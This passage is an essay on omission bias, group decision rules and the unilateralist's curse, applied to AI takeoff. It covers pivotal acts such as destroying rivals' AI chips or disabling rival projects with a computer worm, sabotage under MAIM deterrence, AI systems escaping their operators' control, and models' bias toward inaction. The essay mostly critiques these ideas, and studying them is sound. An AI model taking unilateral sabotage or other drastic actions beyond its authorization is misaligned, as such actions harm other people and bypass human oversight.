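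MacAskill's main illustration has aged badly. In 2022, he used the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, to show how much a movement could lose by being timid about outreach. Bankman-Fried had an estimated $24 billion and planned to give nearly all of it away. If 7,000 people had pledged to give and only he ever did, each pledge would still have been worth over $2 million on average, about 30 times an early estimate that critics had called too optimistic. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The asymmetry in blame is still real, but the episode is a warning about estimating what a group loses by not acting, since the missed gains are hypothetical and easy to inflate.

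### What the vaccination experiments found

Psychologists have looked for the same asymmetry in the laboratory. They call it omission bias, a tendency to judge harm from action more harshly than equal or greater harm from inaction.

The best-known experiments are Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron's from 1990. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) describes one in which participants imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would remove that risk but could kill some children. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their child.

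Someone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any vaccine risk below 10 deaths in 10,000. Most answered well below 9. Among those who showed this reluctance, the average was about 5 in 10,000, and some wouldn't accept any risk from the vaccine at all. A parent who stops at 5 would turn down a vaccine that kills 6 children in 10,000, leaving the child two-thirds more likely to die than if vaccinated.

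The reluctance to vaccinate shrank sharply when the experimenters added that the children the vaccine would kill were the same ones who would have died of flu. This suggests people had been counting deaths from the vaccine separately from deaths from the disease, and giving more weight to the deaths they would be responsible for.

Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, doubt that the experiments show either an omission or a bias. One complaint is that the experiments force people to make complicated trade-offs between how likely an outcome is and how bad it is. When Connolly and Reb asked only how serious the symptoms were, 60% of participants rated them the same whether they came from the disease or the vaccine, and only 8% rated the vaccine's as worse. Jiménez, Mesoudi and Tehrani (2020), in *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception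 and recall*, ran a similar test on 202 women, who each imagined a one-year-old made ill by either a vaccine or the disease it prevents. The cause made no difference to how severe they thought the symptoms were or how well they remembered them.

These results narrow the finding more than they refute it. Parents can agree that a fever is equally bad whether it comes from the disease or the vaccine and still refuse to cause it by vaccinating. Jiménez and colleagues also cite several studies in which people who showed the bias in imaginary vaccine decisions were less likely to vaccinate in real life.

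The evidence is firmer for moral judgment than for choice. In a replication catalogued in FORRT's *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, 313 people read about harm done by acting or by keeping quiet, and judged acting more immoral. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) pooled 49 effects from 21 samples and found an average difference of 0.45 standard deviations. That is moderate by psychologists' standards, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was stronger for morality and blame than for decisions. There were some signs of publication bias, although an effect remained after most corrections for it.

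The meta-analysis's figure of 0.45 is the wrong value for shared caution in the five-actor model, because it measures how differently people judge acts and omissions, relative to the spread of those judgments. Shared caution in the model is how far people underestimate good interventions, relative to the size of their errors, and nobody has measured that for AI.

### From cautious people to cautious groups

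A group of cautious people may not act cautiously as a group. In *Bias in Judgment*, Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996) reviewed experiments comparing individuals with groups and found that neither was consistently more biased. Which was more biased depended on the kind of bias, how common it was among the members and, most of all, how the group reached its decision.

Majority voting reduces a bias that only a minority of a group has, but amplifies one that most members share. If each of five people independently has a 40% chance of falling for a bias, the majority falls for it only 32% of the time. If each has a 60% chance, the figure rises to 68%. So if most people in a group are too reluctant to act, voting won't help.

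Groups may also find reasons to hold back that no member had. *Are groups more likely to defer choice than their members?* (White, Hafenbrädl and colleagues, 2011) reanalysed two Dutch experiments in which students chose among three job candidates or hired nobody, first alone and then in groups of three. Only 27 of the 222 students (12%) chose to hire nobody when alone, but 31 of the 74 groups (42%) did. If the groups had taken their most popular option and broken ties at random, about nine would have hired nobody.

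Some of these groups behaved as if one reluctant member had a veto. In six groups, two members preferred the same candidate and the third wanted to hire nobody, and four of those six hired nobody. More often, groups hired nobody because their members disagreed about which candidate to choose. In 33 groups, each member favoured a different candidate, and 12 of those groups hired nobody even though every member had initially wanted to hire someone.

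The experimenters had arranged the information to produce this kind of split, so it was much more common than in ordinary life. They had also made the three candidates equally good overall, so hiring nobody wasn't clearly a mistake. White and colleagues then ran their own experiment at a university open day, where groups of two to eight people, mostly children, chose boats for Ulysses' voyage home. Groups again put off choosing more often than their members would have, but they didn't give every doubter a veto. A rule under which any one member could force a delay predicted 73% of their decisions, while a rule of following the most popular choice, and delaying if delay tied for first place, predicted 82.5%.

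### When one deputy could end a parliament

The Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth gave every deputy in its parliament, the Sejm, a legal veto. Under this *liberum veto*, a single deputy could end a session by objecting. A session's acts passed or failed together, so the objection also cancelled everything the deputies had already agreed.

For a long time the custom did little damage, because deputies argued with objectors until they gave way. Then, in March 1652, a deputy named Władysław Siciński refused to let the session run past its six-week limit and left before anyone could persuade him to change his mind. The others decided that his objection was valid, even though the country was fighting a Cossack uprising and needed money for its army. The king called another session that summer, and it did pass laws, so at first a blocked decision could still be taken up again later.

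Passing laws in the Polish Sejm became harder as vetoes became routine. Of about 150 sessions between 1573 and 1763, roughly a third passed nothing. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763, only one session passed any laws. The neighbouring powers built up large armies, but the Sejm couldn't agree to pay for one.

The veto was likely to block business even if every deputy was honest. If a chamber has 170 members and each has an independent 1% chance of objecting, the chance that at least one objects is 82%. But many of these deputies weren't honest. Russia, Prussia and other powers bribed some of them to break up sessions, and powerful nobles used others in their own feuds. Historians can therefore reasonably argue that the veto was as much a symptom of the state's weakness as its cause. Its defenders also valued it as a protection against royal tyranny, an understandable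 fear in the Europe of Louis XIV.

The best evidence that the veto itself mattered is how quickly the Sejm acted without it. The Sejm could suspend the veto by forming a confederation, which decided by majority. The Sejm that met in 1788 did this, and within weeks it voted to expand the army from about 20,000 to 100,000. In 1791 it abolished the veto altogether. By then Russia, Prussia and Austria had taken a large part of the country, and in 1795 they divided up the rest.

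The Polish parliament's paralysis under the liberum veto is one of the clearest historical cases of irreversible wrongful inaction. It supports majority voting, but not acting alone. Siciński, the deputy whose veto blocked the extension of the 1652 session, was himself acting alone, and under the principle of conformity he should have deferred to the other deputies.

### The vaccine pauses of March 2021

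During the COVID-19 pandemic, several European governments faced a choice much like Ritov and Baron's hypothetical one. On 11 March 2021, Denmark suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine after reports of blood clots, including one death. Norway and Iceland followed the same day, and Germany, France, Italy and Spain did so on 15 March. Throughout, their shared regulator, the European Medicines Agency, advised that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks and that vaccination could continue while it investigated. The agency confirmed its assessment of the benefits and risks on 18 March, and Germany, France and Italy resumed using the vaccine the next day.

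Faranda and colleagues (2021), in *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2*, simulated the epidemic in France and Italy with and without a pause in vaccination. They compared the extra COVID deaths caused by the pause with the clot deaths it would prevent. The extra COVID deaths were far more numerous, even under worst-case assumptions about how common and how deadly the clots were.

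By a rough calculation, waiting for the vaccine was more dangerous than taking it. COVID was then killing about 350 people a day in Italy, a country of 60 million, so waiting four extra days for protection added about 23 in a million to an average person's risk of death. By 22 March, European regulators knew of 18 deaths from the unusual clots among about 25 million people vaccinated in Europe, or 0.7 in a million. Even if they had missed nine out of ten such deaths, waiting would have been about three times as dangerous as vaccination.

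Faranda and colleagues presented their figures as order-of-magnitude estimates, and both calculations depend on generous assumptions. If clinics caught up quickly after the pause, people waited less than four extra days. Averages also hide the large effect of age. COVID rarely killed people in their twenties, and the clots that worried the regulators who paused turned out to be a real side effect. In April, British advisers recommended that adults under 30 be offered a different vaccine where possible, and Denmark stopped using AstraZeneca's entirely.

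Governments also said that a pause would protect public trust by showing that they took safety seriously. It's hard to tell whether it did. A YouGov poll later that month found that majorities in Germany, France and Spain thought the vaccine unsafe, but the clots would have frightened people even without a pause.

On balance, the blanket pauses were probably a mistake for older people and defensible for the young. They also show that excessive caution can come from individual governments. The shared regulator advised continuing the vaccinations, but national governments paused them one after another, each under more pressure to stop because its neighbours had. If they had deferred to the regulator, the vaccinations would have continued.

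### Forgotten failures on both sides

In defense of the principle, Bostrom and colleagues point out that people may remember lone actors who succeeded and forget the ones who failed, especially if the successes were rarer but more dramatic. A list of famous mavericks like Hornbein's can't correct for this, because it leaves out the other Viennese doctors who defied their colleagues and were wrong.

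The reply has limits, because lone actions can fail nearly every time and still do more good than harm overall. Suppose that of every 100 lone actions, 95 do one unit of harm and 5 do thirty units of good. Together they do 55 units of net good. If each failure does two units of harm instead, they do 40 units of net harm. Historians would need to count the small failures to know which case is closer to the truth, and nobody has done so.

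The historical record also omits good ideas that people gave up because others objected. A doctor who thought of hand-washing before Semmelweis but let his colleagues talk him out of it would have left no trace. History therefore undercounts wrongful action by obscure people and wrongful inaction by nearly everyone, so the test that Bostrom and colleagues propose can't settle whether groups hold back too much or too little.

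The sum above may not apply in a fast takeoff. It works only if the group survives its 95 failures long enough to benefit from its 5 successes. One irreversible disaster, whether caused by acting or by holding back, would outweigh all the other outcomes.

### Which way the bias runs in AI

A society could hold back too much from halting AI development even while it builds AI too quickly. Companies don't wait for general agreement before they train a more powerful system, and they have strong commercial reasons to keep going. Anyone considering drastic steps to stop them faces all the pressures on Hornbein's list, along with the criminal law.

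If groups already hold back too much, a norm against acting alone makes matters worse when people invoke it only against those who want to stop. But dropping the norm would also help those who want to build despite others' worries. Hornbein's case rests largely on progress in science and innovation that conformists would have prevented. Because that progress came from building new things, a developer who defies the worriers can claim the tradition more easily than someone who wants to shut a project down.

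Omission bias could also make groups intervene too little or too much, depending on what they count as doing nothing. Baron and Ritov describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which keeping the status quo required action and changing it did not. Participants preferred the change, so they were favoring inaction rather than the status quo. Maurice Schweitzer found a separate preference for the status quo. Training an AI system takes constant work, so a bias toward inaction should make people hesitate to continue. But at an AI company, training also continues unless someone decides to stop it, and stopping feels drastic to the staff.

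People facing such a decision may also ask an AI model for advice, and models have the bias too. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and colleagues, 2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans and found that the models endorsed inaction in moral dilemmas more often than the people did. A second study, with 490 people, found the same.

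*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) separated a preference for inaction from a preference for its results by asking each question in two versions. In one version, a friend will put down a badly injured deer only if asked. In the other, the friend will do it unless stopped. A model that answers "no" both times has chosen inaction, even though the deer lives in the first case and dies in the second.

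Eight models showed omission bias in 6% to 55% of 218 scenarios, which Lee and colleagues had selected because different moral theories disagreed about them. Within each family, the larger model showed less of it. The rate for Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, was 49% in the small model and 11% in a larger one. All eight models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the rates may be lower now. But a low rate doesn't prove good judgment, since the model with the least omission bias, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose action in both versions of a scenario 23% of the time, more than any of the others.

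An adviser with omission bias could tell a company not to halt a training run already under way, and also not to start the same run if it were still waiting for approval. Its advice would depend on whether the run had begun, even if the danger were the same.

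## The case for acting alone when a takeoff is near

A group that holds back too much could change its voting rule or learn to take more risks, and nobody would have to defy it. Some people who worry about AI think there may not be time for that. Their argument has four premises:

1. A fast takeoff is close.
2. Its default result is catastrophic and permanent.
3. A step within one actor's reach would prevent that result.
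4. No legitimate body will approve the step in time.

So the actor should take the step alone.

### The premise that carries most weight

The case for acting alone depends mainly on the premise that one actor's intervention would work. For that to be true, the intervention has to succeed, its effect has to last, and it has to do less damage than it prevents. Believing that a takeoff is close and would end badly is a reason to do something, but it isn't a reason for one actor to do it alone, since people who want an international treaty on AI can believe the same thing.

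Suppose someone gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true. The chance that all four hold is 0.8^4, or 41%, which would justify a great deal if the alternative were extinction. But if the step has only a 10% chance of working, the total falls to 5%. Acting would then prevent a catastrophe about one time in twenty, and it would do more harm than good if it had more than about a 5% chance of causing an equally bad one the rest of the time. Doubt about any other premise also lowers the total, but people have the least reason to be sure that the step would work, because nobody has ever stopped a technology worldwide with a single action.

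The premise about legitimate bodies does not distinguish between officials who had no time to consider the step and officials who considered it and refused. Unlike a lack of time, a refusal by officials who had the same facts as the actor is evidence that the step is a bad idea.

There is good evidence that officials would be slow. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state authorities in the United States could swiftly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. If the company didn't act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. But some of the obstacles are physical. Officials would have to find the hardware, and in two recent events backup power kept data centres running after they lost grid power. Someone acting without permission would face the same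 physical obstacles with fewer resources, so this evidence also makes it less likely that acting alone would work.

Governments could fix some of this in advance. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. Governments also don't have to stay reluctant. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to work out how much states must stand to lose from a race before a moratorium on superintelligence is in their own interest.

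### Yudkowsky's pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the best-known version of the argument in 2022. He expected powerful AI to get easier to build as chips spread and researchers published their methods. He guessed that within two years of one developer becoming able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. He argued that if a careful developer merely refrained, a careless one would still destroy the world. Building a weak, safe AI wouldn't prevent this, because the careless developer would still go on to build a dangerous one.

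Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded that while only one or a few developers have a dangerously powerful AI, one of them must use it to stop everyone else from building another. He called this a pivotal act. His usual example was destroying the world's advanced AI chips, though he said he didn't actually advocate that. He considered the example a slight overestimate of the power needed, but thought nothing much weaker would be enough. An AI that could do something so drastic would itself be dangerous unless it was aligned, meaning that it reliably pursued the goals its developers intended.

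Two of these premises are in tension. The default result is catastrophic because developers probably won't know how to align a very powerful AI, yet the pivotal act requires one of them to have aligned one. If any AI that powerful has an 80% chance of escaping control, a developer that uses one to pre-empt a rival faces the same 80% chance of catastrophe as if it had let the rival go first. Acting helps only if the developer's system is safer than the next one would be, and every developer is inclined to believe that about its own.

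Yudkowsky has also proposed an alternative to acting alone. In a 2023 article for *TIME*, he called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development, with participating governments willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. That is drastic too, but governments that had agreed on a rule beforehand would make the decision.

### Critch's objections

The AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees that humanity needs a large change of course, but in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) he objects to relying on a single person, institution or AI system to make the whole change. His main objection is that intending to act this way can do harm even if nobody carries out the act.

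If AI companies learn that a competitor plans to destroy everyone else's chips, they will fear that it will wreck the world by mistake. Some will rush to carry out their own pivotal act first. Others, or their governments, may attack the project before it is ready.

The company would also have to hire people willing to violate other companies' property and cross national borders for the greater good. Its chief executive would have to worry that one of them might steal a copy of the AI and use it to pursue a different idea of the greater good. The unilateralist's curse would then apply inside the company, where the most confident employee would decide for the rest.

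Critch prefers a "pivotal process", in which many institutions each make part of the change. His example is a network of devices that could physically shut down equipment running rogue AI. It would be a pivotal act if one company imposed the network on the world, but if several states and companies each built and installed parts of it, the change would come piecemeal and cause less alarm. Critch argues that this is safer and more practical than leaving everything to one institution, though he doesn't promise that it would succeed.

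Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the example was less gentle than it sounded. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused to take part. He said he had deliberately chosen a frightening illustration because people can easily make vague plans sound harmless.

This is a fair criticism of the example, since a coercive system is still coercive when twenty governments share it. But it doesn't answer the worry about fear, because a government that helped design the network would have less reason to attack it than one that found it already installed. The more serious weakness of a pivotal process is that if it needs every major power's consent, the most reluctant one can veto it.

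Another defender of pivotal acts distinguished two meanings of "safer". A project can be less likely to cause a disaster itself, or it can make a disaster from any source less likely. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators restricted testing, which limited the harm from faulty tests but let the virus spread undetected. Similarly, a careful AI company that renounced pivotal acts would do less damage itself, but somebody else's AI might still destroy the world. That is wrongful inaction, and Critch's argument addresses it only if a process has a reasonable chance of finishing in time.

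### Kosoy's reply

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, thinks critics of pivotal acts tend to assume a slow takeoff with many competing developers. That makes it unfair to compare their solutions with a pivotal act, which is meant for a fast takeoff that one developer could dominate. Kosoy would still prefer a trustworthy multinational project in a fast takeoff, but that leaves the case where nobody can create one and a single developer can build an aligned AI.

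Kosoy proposes that the developer make a set of public commitments, most importantly never to make anyone predictably regret supporting the project or not opposing it. The developer would obey international law, compensate economies it disrupted, and avoid upsetting the balance of power. Kosoy allows two exceptions to obeying the law. The developer could let certain prisoners, such as those facing execution, leave for space colonies it would build. It could also break any law as far as was absolutely necessary to prevent a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war or worse. For example, it could sabotage a laboratory that was about to release a deadly AI if nobody could persuade the laboratory to stop or get the authorities to act in time.

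These commitments would answer much of Critch's objection if other people believed them, but rivals have little reason to. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. The exception for catastrophes is also a problem, because the developer itself would decide when breaking the law was absolutely necessary. If five developers adopted the same rule, the one most convinced of an emergency would be the first to invoke it.

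Kosoy is right that a process suited to a slow takeoff may be useless in a fast one. But Critch's worries about fear don't depend on a slow takeoff, because companies are forming their intentions now, before anyone knows how fast takeoff will be. If it is slow, the companies will have raced and alarmed each other unnecessarily.

### Whether the ability is itself a warning

A commenter on Critch's earlier post about pivotal acts proposed a compromise. Nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but a well-meaning developer who happens to be able to carry one out perhaps should. Being able to destroy every competing AI project is evidence that powerful AI has arrived, that rivals are close behind, and that the takeoff is fast. It also suggests that regulation has failed, since it didn't stop this developer from getting so far.

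The strength of that evidence depends on how often a developer would have the same ability in a slow takeoff. Suppose the developer gives a fast takeoff a 20% chance. If developers in its position have the ability 50% of the time in fast takeoffs and 10% of the time in slow ones, discovering the ability should raise its estimate to 56%. If they instead have it 40% of the time in slow takeoffs, the estimate should rise only to 24%.

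The second case is plausible. Somebody replied that an AI might spend a month finding flaws in widely used software and then disable rival projects with a computer worm. That would be a powerful weapon, but it wouldn't mean that AI was about to become vastly superhuman. The developer might also be wrong that it could disable its rivals, since it couldn't test an attack on all of them without launching one.

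Even if the emergency were certain, that wouldn't show that the developer's own AI was safe. The commenter recognised the danger of rushing, but thought ordinary cost-benefit analysis could handle it unless there was a reason to expect teams to be systematically biased. The unilateralist's curse is such a reason, even if no single team is biased. If five developers each made an honest calculation about their own AI, the most optimistic one would still decide for everyone.

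### What anyone could know in advance

In the discussion of Kosoy's plan, a sceptic asked what evidence could show beforehand that a takeoff would be fast, that one developer would dominate it, and that the proposed act would work. Kosoy replied that the developer would only need to know that its AI was aligned, which it would learn from detailed mathematical theory backed by experiments. The aligned AI could then look for plans that respected the commitments and stop if it found none.

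That would be a real answer if anybody had such a theory. It also changes the argument substantially, because the developer would be acting on proof about its own system rather than a forecast about everyone else's. Someone without a powerful AI, such as an employee considering sabotage, couldn't use this answer.

The sceptic also suggested choosing an act that works if the takeoff is fast and does no harm if it isn't. This is a sensible test, and most drastic proposals fail it. Destroying data centres would do enormous damage whatever the speed of the takeoff. The sceptic worried most about a plan that slightly improved humanity's chances in a fast takeoff while doing huge harm in every other case. Suppose a fast takeoff has a 10% chance, and the act would raise the chance of survival in it by five percentage points but lower it by one point in the other 90% of cases. The act would add 0.5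 points overall and take away 0.9, a net loss of 0.4 points.

A warning sign in the AI systems themselves, such as a sudden jump in how fast they improve, could raise the probability of a fast takeoff above 10%, but other people could usually see it too. If the sign was clear enough to justify sabotage, it might also be clear enough to persuade a government, and if nobody else found it convincing, the actor would have reason to doubt it. The case is harder when the evidence is secret, as when an employee sees results that the company is hiding. Even then, the first remedy would be to show them to someone with the authority to act.

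### When states threaten each other's projects

Governments can act alone too, and they have far more power to stop a rival. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using that power for deterrence, in a system they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that tried to dominate the others through AI could expect them to sabotage its project before it was finished. The sabotage could start covertly, move on to open cyberattacks and end with physical attacks on data centres.

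Any state able to sabotage another's attempt to build superintelligence can in effect veto it, without winning a vote or persuading an ally. Hendrycks and Khoja write that rivals would disrupt projects "whenever a rival perceives them as imminent threats", so the most fearful of these states decides whether a project can continue.

Under MAIM, though, no single country can block a halt by refusing to join, because any of the others can impose one. This solves the veto problem for halts but brings back the unilateralist's curse. With the error rates used earlier, if two states are able to strike a project that should continue, there is a 29.2% chance that at least one of them would attack it.

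The main criticism is that states couldn't tell when to strike and striking wouldn't achieve enough. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) applies a standard checklist for deterrence, which requires a line rivals can monitor and a threat that can stop whoever crosses it. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that this leaves very little time to respond, and that companies approach the line so gradually that no single step would clearly justify an attack. Inspections would help, but the threat of sabotage is supposed to make states accept them, and that threat isn't credible without inspections to detect violations.

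Sabotage may also only delay AI development. Developers can restore an earlier copy of a damaged model, and their computers are spread over many sites. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games its analyst had seen, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both sides' AI projects without halting either. The sample is small, but it fits the doubt about whether one actor's step would work. MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres.

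Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that a state might not know who had sabotaged it, which makes retaliation uncertain. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because its purpose is to disrupt a project before it succeeds. They also think ambiguous lines can deter. For example, no country has tested how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be before the United States responded with nuclear weapons. They say that in most projections automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time to act.

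Defenders of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) have the stronger argument about retaliation, but on timing they concede that MAIM works best if the takeoff is slow enough for spies to notice it and governments to exchange warnings. If the takeoff took days or weeks, the threat of sabotage might come too late, and acting alone looks most necessary in that same case.

Better security could make matters worse. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and that this would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves think that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

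Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see reasons to doubt that China or the United States would attack the other over its AI research. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over what looks like harmless research. But Rendall et al. think either country might take the risk if its rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

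### The preventive war that nobody started

Americans had a similar argument at the start of the nuclear age. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and some people wanted it to use that advantage before it disappeared. The philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. Calls for an attack grew louder after August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, about four years earlier than American intelligence had thought most likely.

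The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory who helped design the American atomic bomb, was among the most extreme advocates of attacking the Soviet Union first. His 1957 obituary in *Life* quoted him as saying in 1950, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. A few days later the press reported that General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, had offered to destroy the Soviet bomb sites within a week if ordered to.

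The advocates' reasoning closely matched the four premises. They thought that a large Soviet arsenal was only a few years away, that it would probably lead to a far worse war, and that an early attack could prevent this. They also feared that a democracy would never decide in time.

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows why they were in such a hurry. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D the damage from a nuclear war if it doesn't, and I the cost of the attempt. If waiting is safe, striking pays only when the prize is worth more than:

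(I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. The prize must then be worth at least 12 if the chance of success is 90%, and at least 910 if it is 10%. In 1950 the United States had about 300 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union perhaps five, so anyone who expected to need a first strike eventually had a reason to strike immediately. But the formula assumes that mutual fear of retaliation makes waiting safe, and von Neumann thought that war was very probable anyway. *Strategic Preemption* argues that waiting would be unsafe in an AI race, because whoever came second could not retaliate.

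The weakest part of the case was the belief that an attack would work. In May 1949 a committee of American officers led by General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the bombs could kill as many as 2.7 million people but wouldn't by themselves make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. Even a successful attack on Soviet bomb facilities would have left scientists who knew how to rebuild them, so the United States might have had to attack again every few years or occupy the country.

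President Truman rejected preventive war in a broadcast on 1 September 1950, and the Air Force suspended Anderson. No general could have acted on his own judgment anyway, because the civilian Atomic Energy Commission still held the bombs' nuclear cores. President Eisenhower wondered privately in 1953 whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment, but his administration formally ruled out preventive war the following year.

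The Soviet Union went on to build tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, as the advocates had feared. The nuclear war they expected never came, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

One peaceful outcome is weak evidence that they were wrong about the danger. Suppose a historian in 1950 thought two views equally likely, one giving a 50% chance of nuclear war by 1991 and the other 5%. Four decades without such a war should have lowered the historian's confidence in the gloomier view only from 50% to 34%. If the gloomier view had put the chance of war at 90%, confidence in it should have fallen to about 10%. So the outcome counts heavily against people who were nearly certain of war, but much less against those who thought it was a coin toss.

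There were also close calls, including the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the false alarm that Petrov dismissed in 1983. Even with a 2% risk of nuclear war every year, the world would have had a 43% chance of avoiding one from 1949 to 1991. Rendall and colleagues warn that the absence of nuclear war so far has made states complacent about deterrence, which they think is almost certain to fail eventually.

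Nobody can say how many people Truman saved by not attacking, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the United States had attacked. The Harmon committee's estimate is better evidence against those who called for war than the peace that followed, because they could have read the estimate beforehand.

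## Whether careful individuals can correct the error without a vote

People may be able to avoid both deference, which hands their decision to others, and acting alone, which makes everyone else live with one person's estimate. The unilateralist's curse and the veto problem arise because people follow their own estimates without asking why the outcome should depend on them. If people asked this and adjusted for the answer, they might not need a vote or a strong norm.

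### Supposing that one's choice matters

An actor is in the decisive case when its choice changes the outcome, given what the others choose. If any one of five companies can carry out an intervention, a company's choice matters only when the other four decline, because otherwise the intervention happens anyway. So the company should ask how good the intervention is likely to be, assuming that four other capable companies have considered it and declined.

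A company with a veto should make the opposite assumption, that the other four companies all favor the intervention, because its veto changes nothing if another company is also blocking. It should then ask how harmful the intervention can be if four capable groups think it is worth doing.

A company can assume that its choice is decisive without finding out what the others think, because otherwise its choice makes no difference. Sensible bidders avoid the winner's curse in the same way, by bidding what an item would be worth to them if they won, which is less than their first estimate. Economists call this bid shading.

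### How far to move the threshold

Bostrom and colleagues calculate the adjustment for a simple case in which the true values of interventions and the errors in people's estimates both follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. Someone deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero. With two actors, each should act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and with four, only if it exceeds 1.

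An actor whose estimate is exactly 0.54 has nothing to gain, on average, by going ahead. In this model half of any estimate is error, on average, so the estimate alone implies an expected true value of 0.27. But the actor's choice matters only if the other actor declined, which means that the other estimate was below 0.54. That lowers the expected value by another 0.27, to zero. For an estimate of 0.3, the same reasoning lowers the expected value from 0.15 to about −0.10, so an intervention that looked mildly good would do harm on average.

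Blocking an intervention worth V* amounts to carrying out its prevention, which is worth −V*. Because the bell curves are symmetric, the threshold for acting also applies to blocking, with the sign reversed. With two actors, a veto holder should block only if they value the intervention below −0.54, and with four, only if they value it below −1. A veto holder in a group of four who values the intervention at −0.7 should therefore let it through, despite thinking it harmful.

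When any one of four people can act, a threshold of 1 cuts the chance that a harmful intervention worth −1 goes ahead from 49.9% to 8.8%. But a good one worth +1 now fails 6.3% of the time, up from almost never. Under a veto rule with a threshold of −1, the good intervention is blocked 8.8% of the time and the harmful one goes ahead 6.3% of the time. Four people who pooled their estimates and acted on the average would do better, making each mistake 2.3% of the time.

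The thresholds are also stable. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, considers identical actors who share a goal and cannot communicate. If they all adopt the rule that works best when everyone follows it, none can do better by departing from it alone. But letting the tallest person decide, a silly rule that Bostrom and colleagues use as an illustration, does nearly as well and requires no calculation.

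### Why following a favourable signal is not stable

The reasoning becomes less intuitive when people have only a crude idea of whether an intervention is good. Petersen examines this case in a forum post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, using a model of juries from Feddersen and Pesendorfer's *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). Each actor gets either a favourable or an unfavourable signal. Suppose the intervention is equally likely to be good or harmful, each signal is right 75% of the time, and everyone wants to go ahead if the intervention is more likely to be good than harmful.

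Suppose two of three actors follow the obvious rule of acting on a favourable signal. The third actor's choice then matters only if both of the others got unfavourable signals. One favourable signal against two unfavourable ones leaves a 25% chance that the intervention is good, so the third actor should hold back even with a favourable signal. With fifteen actors, one favourable signal against fourteen unfavourable ones leaves a chance of about one in 1.6 million.

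But if everyone reasons this way, nobody acts whatever their signal, so the others' silence carries no information. An actor with a favourable signal then has a 75% chance that the intervention is good and should go ahead, which is where the reasoning started.

The way out is to act on a favourable signal only some of the time. If n is the number of actors and p the chance that a signal is right, the chance of acting has to be:

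(r − 1) / (rp − (1 − p)), where r = (p / (1 − p))^(1/(n − 1))

With fifteen actors and 75% accuracy, this probability is about 15%. Most actors with favourable signals therefore stay quiet, so one actor's silence is only faint evidence against the intervention. Fourteen silences together exactly offset an actor's own favourable signal. That actor then sees a 50% chance that the intervention is warranted, has no reason to prefer either choice, and is willing to randomise.

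Bostrom and colleagues had noticed this in a footnote to their working paper. In their version, each actor sees a red or a green light, and the green light is right 75% of the time. They point out that several actors do worse if they always act on green than if each acts on it with some lower probability, which should shrink as the group grows.

The table shows how fifteen such actors do under different rules.

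| Rule among fifteen actors, each right 75% of the time | Harmful intervention goes ahead | Good intervention fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may act, and each follows their own signal | 98.7% | Almost never |
| Any one may act, and each allows for the decisive case | 42.6% | 17.7% |
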